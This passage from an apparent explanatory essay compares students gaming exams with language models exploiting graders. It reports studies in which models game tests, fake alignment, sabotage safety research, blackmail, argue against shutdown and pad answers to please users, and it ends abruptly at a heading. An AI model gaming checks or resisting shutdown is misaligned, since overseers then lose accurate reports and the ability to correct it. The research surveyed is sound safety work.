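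When the researchers started instead from a model trained on 78,000 demonstrations that were more varied, RL improved its performance on the outside benchmarks, with or without partial credit. They suggest that a model with more skills has less need for shortcuts because it can solve the tasks properly. But the varied set was nearly six times as large as the narrow one, so its size may have helped too. In a separate experiment on filtered tasks, they compared models trained on narrow and varied sets of equal size. The two did about equally well after fine-tuning, but the one trained on varied demonstrations did much better after RL. This suggests that variety improves performance, but the experiment didn't test whether it also prevents exploitation of the grader.

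Yao and colleagues also filtered the collection of 15,000 tasks down to 3,500. RL on this smaller set improved models of four sizes more than RL on the full set did. On average, the gains were 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. Better checks may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers had also removed tasks that a stronger model failed twice.

Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, so the researchers gave extra reward for checking. The agents then checked more but didn't perform better. Checking may have been correlated with success only because good agents tend to check their work. A teacher who gives a point to every student who writes "I have checked my sources" could easily get the same result.

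### Exploitation learned from demonstrations

All of these models learned to exploit a grader by receiving rewards from it. A model can also learn to do this by imitation. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small, harmless tasks. No grader scored the models themselves, but they still exploited graders in new settings, some more realistic than the examples.

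Some of the models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading, such as trying to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say it needs to be confirmed with more realistic tasks and training. The effect varies between models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking in programming. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model.

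The models fine-tuned in *School of Reward Hacks* may have learned to do what a grading rule mentions, which is a cruder habit than working out what a grader rewards. If they had learned to do whatever the grader rewards, they should also have avoided whatever it punishes. One of the researchers reported in the comments on *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, a post about the work, that whether they did so often depended on the wording of the question. On some questions, the fine-tuned models were worse than the original model at avoiding behavior that they had been told would lower their reward.

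Removing every bad answer from the demonstrations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and two colleagues had a model answer programming problems under instructions that encouraged it to game the tests. They kept only the honest answers and fine-tuned the model on them with the instructions removed. The model became more likely to game tests, even on the same kind of problems it was trained on.

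The final answers were honest, but the reasoning still reflected the instructions. About half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. A model trained to reproduce every token learns this focus on tests along with the solutions. Similarly, the pupil could learn to focus on the examiner from example essays with flawless bibliographies if the margins were full of notes about what the examiner is likely to check.

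The explanation isn't certain. The dataset had only 146 examples, and although the researchers searched it by hand and removed a few doubtful ones, they could have missed others. Many of the reasoning samples also had no obvious problems. But the experiment shows that a developer can't judge demonstrations by their final answers alone. The problem could easily arise in fine-tuning on a model's own filtered responses, as in DeepSeek-R1's training.

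### Shortcuts with permission

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a study of reward hacking in programming tasks from the company's production training. They gave a pretrained model information about possible shortcuts, either in documents or in its instructions, then trained it with RL on tasks where the shortcuts worked. The model learned to use them routinely.

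According to the passages quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the model also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers and frame colleagues, though the training had rewarded none of this. In one test, it pretended to share its developers' aims in half of its responses.

According to the summary of the study in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies reduced this spread. The researchers could prevent the hacking, add safety training on a wide variety of situations, or tell the model during training that taking the shortcut was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model took the shortcut as often as before but was less likely to misbehave in other ways.

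One possible reason is that a rewarded shortcut is weaker evidence of cheating when the instructions allow it. Suppose a model is either a cheat, which takes a shortcut 90% of the time, or an instruction follower, which takes a shortcut 5% of the time when it is forbidden and 80% of the time when it is allowed. Each forbidden shortcut multiplies the odds that the model is a cheat by 18, while each allowed one raises them by only an eighth. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but it may strengthen the tendencies that would have produced the rewarded answer. Like the child who takes a sticker as a message, the model seems to learn different things from the same reward depending on what the reward appears to mean.

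Azarbal and colleagues' result fits this account. They generated answers under instructions that encouraged hacking, then trained the model on those answers without the instructions, so it learned to think about tests without being asked to. Inoculation prompting keeps the permission in the prompt during training, so the model can learn to limit shortcuts to cases where it has permission.

Inoculation doesn't teach the model the criterion. A model allowed to pass tests without solving the problem gets no more practice at solving it, so inoculation mainly limits the damage from a bad check that developers haven't found or can't fix. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment science blog, it is hard to predict which wording will work, and in some cases the effect weakened with longer training.

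It is also unclear how often hacking spreads to other misconduct. In 2026, Sid Black and others at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic study on four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All of this work used programming tasks with exploitable checks. Their paper, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports that the models consistently learned to exploit the checks, but wider misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs.

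## Models given reasons or corrections in words

In the inoculation experiments, adding a sentence that gave the model permission changed what it learned from the same reward. Developers have also added reasons to demonstrations and trained models on a critic's comments instead of a score. Pupils who got explanations did best on new problems, so one might expect explanations to help models too. The evidence on models is recent, and much of the work on reasons comes from Anthropic, which ran the tests itself.

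### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Some developers write a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. They usually then fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document describes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that such conversations can fit several principles, so the model may learn the wrong one. They add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on machine-written documents that discuss the intended behavior and the reasons for it.

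In their first experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same chats, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because she values things most people can afford, because she values American things, or just because she likes cream cheese. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that gave affordability as the reason, and the other on documents that gave American culture as the reason.

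The first copy then tended to prefer affordable items in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the values less, so the chats contributed too.

The chats fit both values, so the documents had to make one more likely, and the chats then taught the model to act on that value. Similarly, a pupil whose example essays all cite five books could stop worrying about the number if her teacher explained what references are for. The experiment also shows that a model can adopt whichever reason its developers give it, including a bad one.

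### An email agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment, in which a model operating tools does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles email for a company and discovers from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were all single chat exchanges, so the model had to apply what it learned from them to a long task with tools.

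The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with little information about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers compared their method with fine-tuning on demonstrations that included written reasoning.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
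|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning. Both methods supplied reasons, one with each example and the other in a separate and much more varied body of text, so the table doesn't compare giving reasons with giving none.

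The advantage of training on documents may shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well if it had trained on the documents. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. But when it trained on the largest numbers of demonstrations with reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents as with them. Misconduct was near zero in both cases, so a harder test might still show a difference. The savings also don't count the documents themselves, and this comparison used one training run per setting.

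### Explained rules and extra rules

More detail might help even if it doesn't explain anything. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third split them into many subrules. The last two were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

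A pupil who knows only that sources must exist could cite a real book that has nothing to do with her claim. A subrule that the source must support the claim would prevent this. If she knows that readers use references to check what she writes, she can work out that subrule herself, along with others her teacher didn't think of. The results fit this account, although a good list of subrules gave part of the benefit.

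### Good conduct with and without its reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried a more direct comparison at Anthropic, keeping the demonstrated conduct the same and varying the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average misconduct rate of 22% across three tests that gave it an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

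The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. They generated thousands of these dilemmas, had Claude respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. After fine-tuning, the model still misbehaved in 15% of test cases, even though every training example showed the right conduct in almost the same situation.

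They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The best version of this instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only responses in which the model resisted the temptation. These responses were more likely to discuss ethics and values, whereas the earlier ones might ignore the chance to misbehave. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The reasoning was part of the visible response, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking.

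Repeating some of these measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. The instruction may have changed other features of the responses, such as their length or tone, but the results are still fairly good evidence that a model learns from the reasons in a demonstration as well as from the behavior.

Azarbal and colleagues had used almost the same procedure with a bad instruction. They trained their model only on honest answers, but it gamed tests more often. In both experiments, the training examples showed good conduct, and the text around them affected what the model learned. I find the agreement persuasive because the effects went in opposite directions.

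### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on near-copies of the test also generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anybody in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had learned the right behavior for the test but hadn't fully learned the criterion, and this can happen even when the grader isn't flawed.

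Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the misconduct rate to roughly 1%, about the same as with 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment.

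The choice of topic can't account for much of this improvement. To make the dataset, Claude drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reviewed the conversation using the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than before training. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison is less informative about reasons than the one between 15% and 3%. The rewriting also complicates the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens, because the larger dataset wasn't rewritten this way.

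Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of these, without any examples of the test situation, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate set of runs, models first trained on such documents kept their advantage through later RL aimed at harmless behavior.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of its contents also blackmailed less, which they take as evidence that the models had partly internalized it. But training on more documents might improve both measures for different reasons. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a pupil may be able to say what her teacher believes about sources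 without believing it herself.

### What the comparisons leave out

None of these experiments compared reasons with scores on the same dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it was quicker to work with. They mention that RL on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but give no figures. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence that some demonstrations teach more than others, but weak evidence that demonstrations teach more than grading.

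*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026), however, reports that RL on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This suggests that scores can also teach conduct that carries over to new situations. A direct comparison would train one copy of a model on explained demonstrations and another on scores for its own answers to the same prompts, then test both on cases where the grader makes mistakes.

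Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a grader if its training rewarded that. They also point out that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that other companies' models may respond differently.

### Checks by other researchers

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried a much simpler version of the idea. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other topics, such as gifts. They wanted it to box those answers too. Some versions of the training data had a fixed sentence before each solution.

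| Sentence before each solution in training | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The statement worked best, even when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training signal, and the model then boxed 97.4% of its answers. But a sentence unrelated to boxes produced more than half of the effect, and the researchers don't know why. Other irrelevant sentences helped less, with results as low as 21.5%. Some of the benefit that other studies credit to reasons may therefore come just from extra text in the demonstrations. The statement is also a rule that gives no reason for using boxes, so this experiment is closer to stating the criterion than to explaining it.

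Reasons can also make bad conduct generalize. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models to argue against being shut down. They had GPT-4.1 write answers and then rewrite them with more explicit reasons for keeping the model running. Models trained on the rewritten answers argued most strongly for their own survival in 36 new scenarios. In one scenario, a model working as a university help desk kept recommending that it stay available during an account migration, although the user had repeatedly asked only for a short note. The comparison answers still contained practical arguments for keeping the model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with no reasons at all.

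The researchers also examined the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released. Training on Claude's answers had lowered their accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Mixing in ordinary questions that Qwen had answered itself restored most of the lost accuracy without bringing back the misconduct. This agrees with the evidence that models forget less when they learn from text close to what they would write. In two smaller experiments, however, reasons in the model's own words taught the intended trait less effectively than reasons in a stronger model's words, though they preserved more of the model's science ability.

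Further training can also weaken good conduct. When de la Fuente and Conmy continued training on harmless, unrelated examples, the model trained only on demonstrations lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one first trained on documents lost up to 39%. They ran this comparison only once, but the difference is large.

Other companies have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents saying that Gemini has certain traits, then on chats in which it shows them, and found that the chats made the model show the traits reliably in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the benefits of training on documents tended to fade after reasoning training and carried over poorly to realistic agent tasks.

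Documents also seem to be a poor substitute for permission in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mix of ordinary pretraining text and about 56,000 generated documents, which presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. This training did not inoculate the model against the broader misalignment that can follow from reward hacking. Inoculation prompting gives much the same explanation, but in the prompt where the model takes the shortcut. A general belief that shortcuts are acceptable may not affect what a model learns from a particular reward.

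### What remains of a comment

Unlike a reason in a document, a comment on the learner's own work can say what was wrong with it and how to fix it. For example, a teacher might write on a pupil's essay, "Your argument is clear, but I couldn't find the second book in any catalogue." Most training methods keep only part of the information in such a comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges the methods by how much they compress it.

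| Kind of training | What the learner gets from such comments |
|---|---|
| Conditioning on the feedback | The whole comment, together with an essay |
| Filtered self-improvement | Essays good enough to keep |
| Process supervision | A score for each step of the argument |
| Preference training | A signal that one essay was better than another |

A comparison between two essays doesn't tell the learner that the argument was clear, that the problem was a book, or that the teacher looked in a catalogue. The last detail is especially useful for inferring the criterion, because it suggests that the teacher cares whether sources exist rather than merely disliking the book's title.

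A single score for the final outcome doesn't show the learner where it made a mistake or explain the mistake. Scores for separate steps show the location without using words, and Tayal and colleagues report that they work substantially better than outcome scores for this reason. Comparisons remain popular because they are cheap to collect, especially when another model makes them.

Keeping the full comment risks teaching a model to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong. A model that always accepts corrections will become sycophantic and agree, for example, with a user who insists that muscle turns into fat. Asking a model to criticize its own work avoids the user's mistakes but not the model's, since it will overlook errors caused by gaps in its own knowledge.

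### Asking for a good comment

Luo and colleagues built a method, called a feedback-conditional policy, that keeps the whole comment. A model answers a prompt, and a critic comments on the answer. The researchers then put the comment before the prompt and train the model to produce that answer. The model thus learns what kind of answer leads to what kind of comment. Users of the trained model put a favorable comment before their question to steer the model toward an answer that would deserve it.

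If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the critic would respond with comment $c$, then the ideal result of this training is

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p_0(y \mid x) \, q(c \mid x, y)$$

The history example shows how comments could help. Its careless grader approved answers with invented sources more readily than honest ones. If his only comment is "approved", asking the model for answers that would get that comment raises the rate of invented sources from 10% to 11.1%, the same increase as training on the answers he approved.

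Now suppose the grader looks up the sources in one answer out of ten and, if they exist, writes "I looked these up." An answer with invented sources can't get this comment. A model that learns the pattern perfectly will therefore invent no sources when someone asks for an answer that deserves the comment, even though the grader's approval still favors invention. If he also writes the comment on 1% of the answers he hasn't checked, about 1% of the model's answers will contain invented sources. If he writes it on every answer, it has no effect. In this example, comments make a flawed grader more useful because they show which of his judgments to trust.

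Luo and colleagues didn't test this possibility. They tested whether comments could teach reasoning to Qwen2.5-7B as well as scores do. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments. It also supplied the scores for the main rival method, GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each answer's score with its group's average.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
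| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments on the starting model's answers | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, with further rounds on new answers | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Training a model on comments about a fixed set of answers worked slightly less well than fine-tuning it on correct answers. The model improved much more when it wrote new answers while aiming for a good comment, received a comment on each, and trained on those answers and comments. It then did about as well as the best methods that used scores. As in the comparisons of SFT with RL, the model benefited greatly from learning from its own current answers.

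The model's accuracy depended on the comment in the prompt. On one mathematics test, it got 68.5% of the problems right when the prompt contained a favorable comment and 17.1% when it contained a scathing one. The starting model got 63.8%. Training on bad answers did not stop the model from giving good ones, because the comments marked which answers were good and which were bad.

In later rounds, GPT-5-nano gave Luo and colleagues' model lower scores than the GRPO model, although both were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. It does suggest that the GRPO model had learned something that raised its scores without making its answers more accurate. But the comments could also be exploited. When the requested comments praised conciseness, short answers received more of this praise, and training on those answers made the next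 ones even shorter. The researchers had to remove comments about length to keep the training stable.

The method also relies partly on answer keys, because the researchers built the first dataset by choosing one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. The feedback also came from a model. Less professional comments, written in the style of ordinary users, lowered average accuracy in mathematics by 2.5 points.

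### A user's reply as a mark and a correction

People often give chatbots feedback without meaning to. A user who writes "You should have checked the file first" tells the assistant both that it did badly and what it should have done. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts both kinds of information from such replies to train OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own computers.

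The first kind is evaluative. A judge model scores the agent's action as +1, −1 or 0, based on the user's reply. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward for an RL update. Even a repeated question provides this signal, because it suggests that the user wasn't satisfied.

The second kind, which the researchers call directive, is closer to instruction. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply, it condenses it into a short hint. The researchers add the hint to the original prompt and use the same model, now with the hint, as a teacher. The student doesn't get the hint. For each possible next token, the training signal depends on

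$$\Delta = \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt, hint}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the hint raises a token's probability from 5% to 40%, $\Delta$ is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, and training makes the token more likely even without the hint. The researchers limited $\Delta$ to between −1 and 1 so that a few extreme values couldn't destabilize training. They also generated several hints and chose the one that led to predictions overlapping most with the student's. The combined method adds the losses from the two signals with equal weight.

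To compare the signals, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments for pupils. None of them stated their preference in the first message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the preference three times in a row.

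| Method | Sessions needed, all users together | Sessions needed, users trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative and directive signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in a memory system (Mem0), no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining the evaluative and directive signals gave the fastest learning, but the directive signal alone was by far the slowest. Wang and colleagues explain that corrections contain more information but occur less often. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" is enough to assign a mark but contains no correction. The choice of hints also mattered. In runs with a larger model, the combined method needed 12.5 sessions when it chose hints by overlap and 16.1 when it chose them at random, while the evaluative signal alone needed 15.8. Adding poorly chosen corrections may therefore be no better than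 adding none.

With separate users, a system that only kept notes did as well as the combined training. An assistant may therefore not need retraining to remember a user's preference.

The experiment also measured only whether the agent satisfied its users. The teaching assistant counted grading as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!" An agent could meet both standards by padding its grading and praising everyone. The researchers didn't measure whether the grading was accurate or the praise deserved, so faster learning could mean that the agent inferred what the users wanted sooner, or just that it found out sooner what they would accept. A user's false correction could also become a hint, unless the judge recognized it as false.

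### Learning to predict the feedback

Giving feedback only to a teacher model may not make full use of the feedback. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, studied agents that receive feedback from software, such as a tool's output or a program's error message. They found that using the feedback only to inform a teacher model, much as the directive signal does, brought modest gains, so they also trained the agent to predict the feedback its actions would produce.

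With Qwen3-8B, this raised the success rate on a simulated customer-service test by 6.4 percentage points over SDPO, a method in which feedback only informs the teacher. On a test of writing code to use various apps, the task completion rate was 10.7 points higher than SDPO's. The new method also beat GRPO by 4.1 and 3.6 points on the two tests, although only GRPO had access to rewards for success. These figures imply that SDPO did worse than GRPO on both tests, so the richer feedback worked better than a plain score only when the agent also learned to predict the feedback.

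Predicting feedback doesn't always help. Luo and colleagues applied an existing method, which trains a model to write critiques, to the brief comments from their own experiment, and the model's average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The type of feedback may explain part of the difference. An agent that predicts error messages learns how the software works, which it needs to know to do the task, whereas a model that predicts a teacher's comments learns how the teacher reacts, even when the teacher misses mistakes.

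## Observation of classrooms and deployed models

In an experiment, researchers choose the learner's feedback and often build flaws into the grader themselves. People who observe a school or a released chatbot control neither. They can discover whether and how learners exploit graders when nobody has arranged it, but they have more trouble finding out which kind of feedback led to the exploitation, because pupils and chatbots usually get several kinds at once.

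### Law students and their examiners

In the early 1970s, C. M. L. Miller and Malcolm Parlett studied law students at the University of Edinburgh who were preparing for their final examinations. Thirty of the 34 students in the class took part. Miller and Parlett used interviews, questionnaires and observation to find out how far the students looked for cues about what their examiners wanted, and they distinguished three groups. Joughin (2010), in *The hidden curriculum revisited*, gives the size of each group. Gibbs and Simpson (2005), in *Conditions Under Which Assessment Supports Students’ Learning*, quote Miller and Parlett's book on the results of two of the groups. Gibbs, in *53 Powerful Ideas All Teachers Should Know About*, adds that one group, the cue-seekers, got Firsts, the highest class of British degree.

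| Group | Students | How they prepared | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-seekers | 5 | Went to staff to find out their interests and the likely questions | First |
| Cue-conscious | 11 | Picked up hints that staff dropped, but didn't go looking for them | Upper second |
| Cue-deaf | 14 | Worked hard and tried to cover everything | Lower second |

Studying the examiners seems to have helped the cue-seekers, but there were only five of them, and they may have been more able or more confident to begin with. Joughin also points out that people often cite this study to show that students look for cues, although the cue-deaf were the largest group.

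It's hard to tell from the degree results whether the successful students had learned the criterion or how to please the grader, because either would have raised their marks. A lecturer who says "this case is really important" may be telling the class what a good lawyer needs to know, and a student who notes it is learning the criterion. Gibbs also describes students who tried to learn about the grader by taking a lecturer for a beer, hoping he would let slip an exam question, or by trying to find out which theorist he favored. Marking by a panel of lawyers who didn't know the lecturers' tastes might have shown which students had learned the criterion.

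### Leaving out half the course

Students can exploit an exam even if nobody gives them hints. According to Gibbs, students at Edinburgh might work out from past exam papers that they would have to answer four questions out of eight, and that the course had eight main topics. They then ignored half the course from the start.

Suppose an exam has eight questions, each on a different topic, and students choose four. A student who has studied only four topics can do as well as one who has studied all eight, and the examiner can't tell them apart. If the examiner instead picks four topics at random and allows no choice, the first student can expect to have studied only two of them, and the chance that she has studied all four is one in 70. Gibbs suggests unpredictable questions without a choice for this reason, though he says they have drawbacks. He also suggests setting many assignments and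 marking a random selection. Even a grader who marks every answer perfectly can leave something to exploit if he looks at only part of the work.

Gibbs and Simpson quote a postgraduate oceanography student who failed an examination after trying to understand the subject. For the second attempt, the student concentrated on passing and got 96%, but reported still not understanding the subject. This is only one person's account, but it is a clear case of a high mark without the understanding it was supposed to indicate.

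Tests that students can't prepare for give better evidence. Gibbs and Simpson describe a 1992 study in which Conway and others tested people who had taken a cognitive psychology course up to 13 years earlier. Their old coursework marks correlated with how much of the course they still remembered and understood, but their examination marks did not. Gibbs and Simpson presume that revising for an examination leads to learning that doesn't last. Coursework might instead measure something different, such as diligence, that helps people remember.

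Lecturers in engineering at the University of Strathclyde once stopped marking weekly problem sheets because they were too busy. Their students stopped doing the problems, and their examination marks fell. The lecturers then required students to assess one another's sheets from time to time, without counting the results toward their marks. Examination marks rose well above where they had been when the lecturers did the marking. So the students had apparently been working for marks, yet they learned more when they had to judge the work themselves, much as Sadler would have predicted. (This compares different periods, so something else may have changed too.)

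Better examinations don't necessarily lead to better learning, though. Joughin concludes from the research on students' study habits that unsuitable assessment can push students into memorizing without trying to understand, but that more suitable assessment may not get them to try to understand. A teacher who closes every loophole may stop students from exploiting the examination without getting them to work out its purpose.

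### Pupils who game tutoring software

Cognitive Tutors are programs that break a mathematics problem into steps and respond to the pupil's work on each one. *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* explains that incorrect answers turn red. A pupil can also ask for hints, and if she keeps asking, the program eventually gives her the answer.

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, who used a tutoring program for two lessons on scatterplots. Some pupils typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or clicked every box in a list, until the program accepted an answer. Others clicked quickly through the hints until the answer appeared. The researchers called both habits "gaming the system".

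Two observers watched the pupils in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, using peripheral vision so that the pupils wouldn't notice. They observed each pupil about eight times. Gaming took up 3% of the time, compared with 11% for chatting about other things. The observers saw 24% of the pupils game at least once. They counted the two gaming habits together, so the study doesn't show which was more common. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that the share of students who game ranges from 10% to 40% across the tutoring systems studied.

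The pupils who guessed exploited evaluative feedback by using the red marks to eliminate wrong answers without thinking about why those answers were wrong. In the education trials, letting learners try again until they were right often worked well, but that presumably depends on learners thinking about each try.

The pupils who clicked through the hints were exploiting instructive feedback, since the last hint gives the correct answer whatever they had typed before. They could choose when to ask for the answer, and they had a reason to copy it because the program then approved it and let them move on. Purely instructive feedback would seem impossible to exploit, because under Sutton and Barto's distinction a learner can't influence it. A teacher who hands out model essays and then marks her pupils' essays creates the same opportunity to copy if she can't recognize a copied paragraph.

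Pupils who gamed a lot learned less. Baker and colleagues compared the eight pupils who gamed in more than 10% of their observations with pupils who never did so under observation:

| Pupils | Number | Score before the lessons | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similarly low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

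The gap between 44% and 78% is misleading, because the pupils who gamed also knew much less at the start. The second row is a fairer comparison. Its 24-point gap is still large, but with only eight pupils in the first group, it could be due to chance. The grouping is also rough, because a pupil caught gaming once in eight observations was already above the 10% line.

Across all 70 pupils, the correlation between gaming the system and the final score was −0.38, and it was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for earlier knowledge and general achievement. No other off-task behaviour was reliably correlated with the final score. For chatting, the correlation was −0.19. Unlike gaming, chatting leaves the pupil with the problem still to do.

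This doesn't establish that gaming caused the poor results. Baker and colleagues suggest that the pupils who gamed may have cared more about finishing than about learning, which would have harmed their learning even when they weren't gaming, or that they may have gamed on the steps they found hardest and most needed to practice. They could not decide between these explanations, but they thought boredom was unlikely, because the pupils who often gamed were off task in other ways about as much as everybody else (15% of the time against 14%).

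Designers had already tried to make gaming the software harder, for example by delaying each hint or leaving out the one that gives the answer. Baker and colleagues warned that this could lead to an arms race and might hurt pupils who used the hints properly. They also considered an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, but acknowledged that it might reward pupils for persuading the software that they were trying to learn, whether or not they were.

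Supervision has a limited effect too. In *Gaming the System*, his retrospective on this research, Baker recalls that a colleague doubted gaming was worth studying because students in her laboratory stopped as soon as she told them to. He found that pupils in classrooms typically started again when the teacher walked away. A laboratory study could therefore easily miss how persistent the habit is.

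Baker and others later looked for causes in the software. They recorded 79 ways in which lessons could differ and found that a combination of them predicted much of the variation in gaming. Observation had given them a plausible cause but not a test of it, so they redesigned a tutor without the suspect features and began an experiment to see whether pupils would game it less.

### When the criteria are written down

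If students exploit examinations because they have to guess what examiners want, teachers could tell them, for example, that every source must exist and support the claim it is cited for. *Transparency in Assessment*, edited by Jönsson and Prins, mentions evidence that explicit criteria can improve students' performance, make them less anxious and help them to manage their own learning.

Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning?*, found that when teachers in post-secondary education and training gave students detailed criteria and coached them to meet each one, the students could end up complying with the criteria instead of learning. For example, a teacher might reduce good use of sources to a checklist item, "cites at least five sources, in the correct format", and return drafts until they meet every item on the list. A student's bibliography could then satisfy the checklist even if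 she had never opened the books, and the finished essay may show more about the teacher's coaching than about what the student can do.

Gibbs reports a similar problem at universities. When detailed learning outcomes and assessment criteria are closely tied to assignments, students say they don't have to study every week or every topic to do well. They can see from the details what they can safely leave out.

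Teachers still have reason to share their standards. If they didn't, a student with a vague idea of the standard might do badly for no good reason, and the cue-seekers would keep their advantage. The trouble seems to come from lists specific enough to follow without understanding them. Explaining what references are for might help the pupil more than a longer list would, as explained rules did for Li and colleagues' models. Torrance's study can't settle this, because the students he observed got objectives, criteria, coaching and feedback together.

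### The GPT-4o update

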